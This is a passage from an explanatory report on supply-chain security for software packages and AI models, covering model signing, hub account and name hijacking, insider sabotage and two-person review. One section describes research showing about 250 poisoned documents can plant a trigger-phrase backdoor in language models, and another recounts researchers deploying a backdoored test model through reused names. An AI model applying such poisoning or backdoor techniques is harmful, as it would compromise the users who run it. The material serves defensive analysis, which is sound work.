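The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends this format. Its sponsors include Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains why a publisher should sign one manifest instead of each file. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine the weights from one version with the configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid. Hashing each file separately is still useful, because a computer can calculate several hashes at once and a user who needs only the safetensors copy of a model can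 check it without downloading the pickle version.

The publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, a company certificate or a Sigstore identity. With Sigstore, the user has to specify the expected identity when verifying the signature. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com, as confirmed by IBM's login service. A user who copies the expected identity from the model's download page gains little protection, because an impostor can put an address they control on a fake page.

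CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature wouldn't reveal an earlier change.

### Which companies sign, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Another page of NVIDIA's documentation says only that signing has "started" and that complete coverage is the eventual goal. The second page may be older, or the goal may cover models that other companies publish in the catalogue. The difference matters because a missing signature is a clear warning only if the publisher signs everything.

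IBM signs all versions of Granite 4.0 on Hugging Face, according to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. IBM released the first of them in October 2025. Later that month, Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on the same hub. IBM still calls model signing an experimental feature.

Google tried a different approach on Kaggle, its hub for datasets and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which publishers upload a model as usual and Kaggle signs it through Sigstore, using the identity of the uploader's Kaggle account. Kaggle then verifies the signature and shows the result. OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated signing, but calls the work an experiment in the same article.

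Elsewhere, verification mostly depends on the user. To follow IBM's instructions, users install a separate tool and type in the expected identity. NVIDIA's software for running models checks each download automatically against a list of checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* treats checking the signature as a separate step. Checksums reliably detect damaged downloads but may not detect tampering by an attacker who can replace both the file and its checksum.

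Schorlemmer and colleagues found that about 0.1% of changes to Hugging Face repositories were signed in 2023. That figure is old, and it covers individual changes rather than whole models, so a repository can mix signed and unsigned changes. Outsiders couldn't check the signatures themselves because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, and the company declined the researchers' request for access to them.

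Nobody seems to have repeated the count since companies began signing whole models. A new count would have to look for the separate signature files, which the 2023 method would miss. It should also weight each model by its downloads, because a few signed models from large companies could matter more than thousands that nobody uses.

Figures for ordinary source code suggest that automatic signing would raise the signing rate far more than asking publishers to sign. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 changes to code and found valid signatures on 33%. GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website. Without those changes and changes made by bots, the rate fell to 9.7%. The excluded changes therefore accounted for about 87% of the valid signatures.

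### Swapped files and stolen accounts

A signature is most useful for detecting changes made to a model after its publisher signed it. CoSAI says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub changing a model, but this is true only if the user verifies the signature and the hub can't produce a new one in the publisher's name.

Kaggle's prototype doesn't meet the second condition. The hub both confirms the uploader's identity and requests the signature, so an attacker who controlled the hub could probably sign an altered model as any user. Sigstore's public log would record the false signature, but the real publisher would notice it only by monitoring the log.

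The two approaches also differ when a thief steals a publisher's hub account. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) lists this among the main threats to model users, who may trust the stolen account because of its badge or download count. If the publisher signs with a key or identity that the hub account doesn't give access to, the thief can upload a new model but can't sign it as the publisher. If the hub signs every upload automatically, the thief's model gets a valid signature too. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out the same weakness in registries that sign whatever they receive.

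Automatic signing is easier for publishers but gives users weaker protection. A hub could offer it to everyone and let large publishers add their own signatures. Users would then need to know which publishers add a second signature, since a thief would leave it out.

### Impostor copies

As with packages, a signature exposes an impostor only if the user expects a different signer. CoSAI argues that if a producer signs everything, nobody can pass off another model as that producer's. But this assumes that users know the producer signs everything and check for its signature.

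Victims of the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face followed instructions to run a script that came with the repository. Even if OpenAI had signed the original, the signature would have protected only people who verified the copy before running anything. Checking the whole folder would have exposed the added script, because the check fails if the folder contains a file that isn't in the manifest.

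An exact copy of a signed model passes signature verification wherever it is hosted. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) notes that a package signed through Sigstore has the same signature on every registry that carries it, so the signature doesn't show which registry supplied the user's copy. This is harmless if the copy is exact, and it lets people use mirrors safely. McCann proposes that registries add their own signatures and that users specify which registry may supply each name. That would help companies whose installers search several registries, but not a user who chooses the wrong name on the intended hub.

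Organisations can also find that a stranger already holds their name. In May 2025, Kastner asked other developers of Debian, a version of Linux, whether any of them controlled the Debian account on Hugging Face (*Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, 2025). The hub later transferred the name to the project. Nothing suggests that the previous holder meant harm. A signature tied to debian.org would have let users tell the project's models from the stranger's before and after the transfer.

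### New owners of abandoned names

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its publisher's name and the model's name. Unit 42 found that when a publisher deleted an account, anyone could register its name. The new owner could then publish a different model under the old model's name, and programs that still used those names would receive the replacement.

In some cases, users had no warning that anything had changed. If a company transferred its models to another account, Hugging Face redirected requests from the old name to the new one. The redirect kept working after the company deleted its old account, until somebody else registered that name. Programs still using the old name then received a model from whoever had registered it, without interruption.

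Unit 42 found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. For each service, the researchers registered one of the names and uploaded a test model with a back door. When they deployed the model through the catalogue, they gained access to the computing environment running it. They then removed the back door. They also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to models whose names were available. Unit 42 doesn't report any criminal use of the technique. After Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily and blocking models whose publishers had disappeared.

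*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) recorded 5,069 deleted Hugging Face apps in 30 days and found nine outside websites that still displayed a deleted app in a way an attacker could exploit. Model signatures wouldn't protect visitors to those sites, because web browsers don't check them.

For models, a signature could expose the new owner, who can't sign with the old publisher's key. This works only if the program requires the old publisher's identity and that identity doesn't pass to the new owner with the name. If a hub signs for its users and identifies them by account name, the new owner gets the old identity too. A permanent account number would avoid this problem, as it did when npm stopped matching repositories by name.

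Users can protect themselves from this attack without signatures. Unit 42 recommends telling the program to fetch one exact version of a model, identified by a code computed from its contents. The new owner's replacement has a different code, so the program stops with an error. This doesn't help users decide whether to trust the first version they choose or a later update. Unit 42 also suggests keeping a checked copy on the user's own systems.

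The table below compares the two ways of signing, assuming that the user verifies the signature and already knows whose identity to expect.

| What happens to the model | Publisher signs with a separate identity | Hub signs with the uploader's account |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters a file on a mirror | Exposed | Exposed |
| An attacker who controls the hub alters it | Exposed | Probably not exposed |
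| A thief uses the publisher's hub account | Exposed, unless the thief can also sign | Not exposed |
| An impostor publishes a fake under a similar name | Exposed | Exposed |
| A stranger registers the publisher's old name | Exposed | Exposed only if the hub doesn't reuse identities |

### Conversions and compressed versions

Many people don't run a model in the form its developer released. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) describes how people fine-tune models (train them further for a particular purpose), combine them, or quantize them. Quantizing means storing each number less precisely to save space. NVIDIA's catalogue lists a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. If that version uses 16 bits per number, reducing this to 4 bits would shrink the model to about 33 GB.

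Any of these changes alters the files' hashes, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Verification fails whether the person who made the conversion was honest or planted something in it, so the failure doesn't help users tell which happened. In a hypothetical case where three quarters of a model's users run other people's conversions, the original signature can protect at most the remaining quarter.

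CoSAI proposes that everyone who changes a model should sign the new version and link it to the signature on the version they started from. This creates a record of who released each version, which is useful if somebody later finds a problem. But a volunteer's signature on a quantized model shows only that the volunteer released those files, not that the files contain a faithful copy of the original.

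A hub could check a quantized model by repeating the conversion and comparing the hashes, provided that the conversion software always produces the same output from the same input. Converting a model takes far less computing power than training one. The hub could also make and sign the common conversions itself, as CoSAI suggests. The simplest solution is for developers to publish and sign their own quantized versions, which would give users less reason to download a stranger's.

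Fine-tuned models are harder to check because fine-tuning is supposed to alter the model's behaviour. Repeating the fine-tuning would require the same data, software and settings, and small differences between machines can still change the resulting weights.

Even in a well-known catalogue, a model may be signed by a company other than its developer. NVIDIA's page for Llama 3.1 has a "Signed" badge, and users verify NVIDIA's models with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature therefore shows that NVIDIA released this copy. Users have to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right files from Meta.

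### Harmful behaviour learned in training

CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. Google says that signatures let users trust a model if the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised". Even secure infrastructure isn't enough if an attacker has added material to the training data.

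An attacker may need very little poisoned data to plant a back door in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of every size they tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The back door made a model produce gibberish when it encountered a particular phrase. The researchers did not establish whether the same number would work for much larger models or more harmful behaviour.

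A developer who unknowingly trained on such data would sign the model in good faith. The hashes would match and the signer's identity would be genuine, but every user who verified the model would still get the back door. Safetensors wouldn't help either, because the back door is in the model's weights.

Software signatures have the same limitation, but a reviewer has a better chance of finding malicious code than a back door in a model. Source code is written for people to read, so a reviewer can compare two versions, see which lines changed and ask why a program for colouring text needs to contact an outside server. Retraining a model may change most of its numbers, and no single number has a meaning that a reviewer could question. Testing can reveal bad behaviour, but it will miss a back door that responds only to one phrase unless a test includes that phrase.

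### What a record of training would need

To be as useful as a package's provenance, a model's provenance would have to identify the training data and its source, how the developer filtered the data, the training code and settings, and any earlier model the developer started from. It would also have to cover every later stage of training, since fine-tuning can add a back door to a clean model.

Several groups have proposed signing information about a model as well as the model itself. CoSAI's most advanced level of signing includes signed statements about how a developer made a model and about its properties, such as a test score. Maruseac and colleagues say that OpenSSF and CoSAI are working to add training data sources and hardware to the signature format. On the signing project's discussion page, ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the same format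 for signed statements works for a model's signature, a record of how it was built, and an inventory of its training datasets and other components.

IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a model's datasets, code, hardware and other components. Sharif's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, proposes a signed chain from the training data to each answer the model gives. Submission of a draft doesn't imply that the organisation supports it.

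A signed record would still be the developer's own account. CoSAI accepts this, and expects users to decide whose statements to trust and to stop trusting anyone who turns out to have lied. Outsiders can rarely check this account by rebuilding the model independently, as F-Droid does with apps, because few could afford to repeat the training of a large model, and developers often can't or won't release the data.

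Hashes could partly solve the problem of secret data. A developer could publish a hash of the training set without revealing its contents, then show the data to an auditor, who would recompute the hash to confirm that it was the same data. Hashing each document separately would be more useful, because if researchers later discovered poisoned documents, the developer could search for their hashes and find out which models had been trained on them. The search would miss slightly altered copies, and it would work only after somebody had found the poisoned documents.

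Most publishers disclose far less than this. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 Hugging Face models, which found that publishers had named the training datasets for only 14% of them. If a popular dataset turned out to contain poisoned documents, users could not tell from the published information whether a model in the other 86% had been trained on it.

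## Insider sabotage and long-lived false identities

A signed record of how a developer built a package or trained a model is only as reliable as the people with authority over the work. Insiders have that authority, so their malicious releases come from the right account, through the right pipeline, with a valid signature.

A legal identity check would affect a disgruntled maintainer, a new owner and an invented contributor differently.

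### Maintainers who acted under their own names

In January 2022, Marak Squires sabotaged two of his own npm packages, colors and faker. research!rsc's *What NPM Should Do Today To Stop A New Colors Attack Tomorrow* (2022), by the programmer Russ Cox, reports that 18,971 packages depended directly on colors and at least 42,000 more indirectly. New installs of command-line tools that used colors began to pick up the sabotaged version at once. The damage reached large projects such as Amazon's aws-cdk and the testing tool Jest, according to CNCF TAG Security's *npm Libraries ‘colors’ and ‘faker’ Sabotaged in Protest by their Maintainer*.

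npm's 2FA rule for its top 100 packages, introduced a few weeks later, would not have stopped Squires, who was using his own account.

On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Brandon Nozaki Miller added code to node-ipc, an npm package he maintained, to wipe data on computers in Russia and Belarus. Computing's *Open source dev sabotages own library to target Russian and Belarusian users* reports that he changed his mind within hours. From version 11, the package instead left users a file with information about the war.

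A legal identity check would not have prevented either attack, because both men were who they said they were and would have passed. It would also have added little deterrence, since they already had public reputations to lose. But these cases don't prove that a known name never deters anyone, because maintainers who consider sabotage and decide against it leave no incident to study.

The check would also have been of little use after the node-ipc attack, because users already knew who Miller was. The difficult question was whether they still trusted him, and what to do about his other packages. Four of them had 4 million downloads between them, according to CNCF TAG Security's *npm Library ‘node-ipc’ Sabotaged with npm Library ‘peacenotwar’ in Protest*.

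### A stranger who took over event-stream

By 2018, the popular npm package event-stream had received almost no updates for about two years. Someone using the account right9ctrl offered to help, and the original maintainer, Dominic Tarr, gave the account publishing rights. The security company Snyk notes that such transfers are common when the original authors can no longer maintain a project.

On 9 September 2018, the new maintainer released a version of event-stream that depended on a malicious package. The package targeted Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet, and stole private keys from accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm learned of it on 26 November, 78 days later. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the registry removed the malicious releases and took control of event-stream. Copay first said that no affected version had reached the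 public, then confirmed that several had.

A legal identity check had the best chance of helping in this case, out of those covered here. npm could require one whenever somebody receives publishing rights to a widely used package. The attacker would have faced the check on receiving those rights, and the rule would affect far fewer people than a check on every publisher. It might have deterred an opportunist, and it would have given investigators a name to start from. But some honest volunteers would refuse, leaving more packages without a maintainer.

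npm considered a different rule in npm's *The security risks of changing package owners*. Under a common numbering convention, a change in the first part of a version number warns users that an update may break their programs, so installers usually don't accept it automatically. npm thought of requiring such a change after every transfer. The malicious event-stream release was numbered 3.3.6. Under the rule it would have had to be 4.0.0, and most existing users would have received it only if they chose to upgrade.

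The rule would also have slowed honest successors, because their security fixes would have reached users as major upgrades. npm was unsure whether adding a second maintainer should count as a transfer. Counting it might discourage projects from taking on help, but not counting it would let an attacker join as a second maintainer and wait.

### The invented maintainer of xz

The attacker behind the xz back door waited before planting it. xz is a compression project whose code is part of many Linux systems, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it as what he called an "unpaid hobby project". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, research!rsc, 2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code changes.

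| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | "Jia Tan" sends a first, harmless patch |
| April to June 2022 | Two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan can change the source code directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a first release |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes the first release with the back door |
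| 28 March 2024 | The developer Andres Freund discovers it and alerts Linux distributors |

The back door would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. It reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, before Freund found it. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that in August 2025 the security firm Binarly found the back door still present in a dozen old Debian images on Docker Hub. Debian declined to remove the images because it regarded them as historical material.

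Kumar and Ens were probably invented too, since their email addresses had never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data. Someone using a third name, Hans Jansen, contributed code that the back door later relied on, then returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the new release.

A legal identity check at npm or PyPI would not have applied to xz, which reached its users through Linux distributors. The code host or the project would have had to check Jia Tan. Even then, the attacker could have tried to use someone else's identity. *Closing the Chain* (2025), a study of three major software supply chain incidents, raises the possibility that the attacker was already using the account to impersonate somebody.

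North Korea's remote IT workers are the best-known evidence that organised groups can pass employers' identity checks, though nobody has shown that North Korea was behind the xz backdoor. The workers' success doesn't show how often such checks fail, because rejected applicants rarely make the news.

The price of an identity would hardly matter to a group prepared to work for years. If Jia Tan's role took a quarter of the time of a programmer paid $100,000 a year (both figures are invented), the almost 28 months from the first patch to the first malicious release would have cost about $58,000. The most expensive code-signing certificates on the black market in 2017 cost $3,000, which would have added about 5%.

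Participants at a July 2025 meeting of government software security practitioners reported that some organisations check the identity of every open-source maintainer whose work they use, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026). The published summary doesn't give the results of these checks.

### Finding false contributors by their behaviour

An alternative is to look for suspicious patterns in a contributor's record. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) tested a search designed to find people like Jia Tan. The final version of the search flagged four contributors, about 0.2% of the users it examined. One was Jia Tan, and the other three appeared to be genuine.

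Evidence of identity helped to clear these contributors. One had met the project's previous maintainer in person and was listed on an employer's website, and another used a company email address that matched the maintainer's domain. A project could therefore reserve identity checks for contributors whose records look unusual, instead of asking everyone for documents.

However, three false alarms among roughly 2,000 users is a rate of 0.15%, which would produce 1,500 false suspects among a million contributors. The researchers also built the search around a case they already knew, so finding Jia Tan is weak evidence that it would find the next false contributor. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of the xz attack, concludes that such a persona is hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic genuine contributor.

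### Whom the threat of punishment deters

A legal identity check can deter a publisher only if it makes punishment more likely:

**Added deterrence = (chance of punishment with the check − chance without it) × cost of the punishment**

For Squires and Miller, the chance of punishment was about the same with or without an identity check, because their names were already public. As an invented example, suppose the check raises the chance of punishment from 2% to 20% for a stranger who takes over a package, and that the stranger would regard punishment as a loss of $500,000. The check then adds an expected loss of $90,000 (18% of $500,000). That should discourage someone who hopes to steal $20,000, but it might not discourage the event-stream attacker, since 100 Bitcoin was worth several hundred thousand dollars in late 2018.

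*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting in March 2025 proposed a penalty for malicious code changes. A heavier penalty increases the last term of the formula, but it has no effect on someone the authorities can't identify or reach.

Even a named insider may escape punishment, because malicious code can look like a mistake. Participants in the July 2025 government meeting noted that an attacker could copy a well-known programming error and later deny bad intent. A legal name helps a court find the defendant but doesn't help prove intent.

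### Insiders at AI companies

AI companies, like other employers, usually already know their employees' legal identities, which is the information an identity check would provide. In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern whom it accused of disrupting the training of AI models. Reuters reported that it later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (Mo and Goh 2024).

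ByteDance alleged that the intern tampered with a research project in June and July after becoming dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources. It said the disruption didn't affect its official projects, according to TechNode (2024). ByteDance called social media claims of millions of dollars in losses and interference with over 8,000 processors "seriously exaggerated". No ruling in the lawsuit appears to be public, so the allegations remain unproven.

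If the allegations are true, the intern carried out the sabotage even though ByteDance knew who they were and could dismiss them. Knowing the intern's identity did allow the company to dismiss and sue the right person. A hub's identity check would not have helped, because the alleged sabotage took place inside the company. Even if a sabotaged model had reached a hub, the check would have identified the publisher as ByteDance, not the intern.

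The prominent cases since then involve theft or alleged spying rather than sabotage. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In October 2026, OpenAI fired an employee accused of planting a listening device in an executive conference room (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*). The employee pleaded not guilty (Ifeng, November 2026).

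DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that, after the OpenAI case, researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can access. Such limits reduce the harm any one employee can do, even if the employer's background check on that person was faulty.

### Requiring a second person's approval

The most direct control on an insider is to require someone else to approve each change. The Intercept (2024) reported that Jia Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval.

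SLSA released its requirements for source code, called the source track, in November 2025. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels.

| Level | Main requirement | What it makes harder for an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version control system | Little, but each version is identifiable |
| 2 | Preserve the history and record who made each change | Hiding a change afterwards |
| 3 | Enforce the project's own rules automatically | Skipping required tests or checks |
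| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to each change | Acting alone |

At level 4, both the author and the reviewer must be people the project trusts to approve changes. If an outsider wrote the change, two trusted people must review it. Approval applies only to the final version, so the author can't get harmless code approved and then replace it.

The code host issues a signed statement of the level each version meets, so a registry or user can require level 4. If an administrator turns the review rule off for an hour, the project can no longer claim that the rule applied continuously, and the record must restart from a later version.

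SLSA's source track requires authenticated accounts but not legal identities, so one person could control two trusted accounts and approve their own work. SLSA expects the project to prevent this, and a legal identity check could help. Without one, Jia Tan might have persuaded Collin to accept Hans Jansen as a second reviewer.

### How much a second reviewer would catch

Nobody appears to have measured how often review stops a malicious insider. The evidence is mostly practitioners' opinions and reconstructions of past attacks. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, for example, describes a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap who changed its code to redirect money to themselves. It says two-person review "could have caught" the change, which is plausible but untested.

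Review fails if the second person is careless, deceived or part of the plot. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, states that the standard doesn't currently address any of these cases. A project can require more reviewers, but SLSA warns of diminishing returns. If each reviewer independently caught half of all malicious changes, the first would stop 50 out of 100, the second 25 and the third about 12. In practice, the later reviewers would probably stop fewer, because a well-hidden change is likely to fool all of them.

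One part of the xz back door was hidden in test files that people can't easily read, and Collin might have approved them if the rules had required his approval. Another part was only in the packaged release, so reviewing the source repository could not have exposed it. Building the release directly from the repository would have left that part out.

An organisation could test its reviewers by planting harmless changes and counting how many they catch. It would have to vary the difficulty, since reviewers who catch obvious tampering might still miss a backdoor like the one in xz. The results would also be hard to apply to volunteer projects, where reviewers have less time.

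### Projects with one maintainer

Review by a second person is least practical for the projects that most resemble xz before the attack. Practitioners at a September 2024 industry meeting said it doesn't work for most open-source packages, which have only one or two active maintainers, according to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025).

The source track's developers disagreed for some time about whether to include the requirement. SLSA (2025) explains that they made it the highest level so that a project with a single maintainer could still reach the first three. But those three levels let the maintainer act alone, so they would have accurately recorded Squires's changes to colors without stopping them.

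Making level 4 compulsory could even help an attacker. Collin was overworked, and the people pressing him wanted him to accept another maintainer. A rule requiring a second person before he could publish would have increased that pressure, and Jia Tan was the obvious candidate. It would be safer for a foundation or a company that depends on the project to provide an experienced reviewer. Somebody would have to pay for this, and the maintainer would have to accept an outsider's involvement.

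Adoption of the source track seems to be early. SLSA's own tool for applying it to GitHub projects was still labelled a proof of concept in July 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. Hennen (2025), a Google engineer, gave a talk on a proof of concept that reached only level 3, which doesn't require a second person.

A small project can restrict who publishes releases more easily than it can review every change. A maintainer can accept a newcomer's code without granting publishing rights, but somebody has to be willing to keep making the releases, and Tarr and Collin both wanted to hand over some of that work.

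### What a second person can review in a model

A reviewer can't read a model's weights the way they can read code. SLSA's draft recommends displaying an altered image so that a reviewer can judge it, but there is no equivalent for weights.

A second person can still review the training code, the settings and the list of datasets. CoSAI advises developers to sign the model when training ends, and that person can also check the model against this signature before release.

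Review might also have caught the tampering that ByteDance alleges, since it involved changes to code. But researchers often change code and settings many times a day, and waiting for a colleague to approve each change would slow their work considerably. A company could let them experiment freely on separate machines and require a second person's approval only for changes to shared systems and to the training of models it plans to release.
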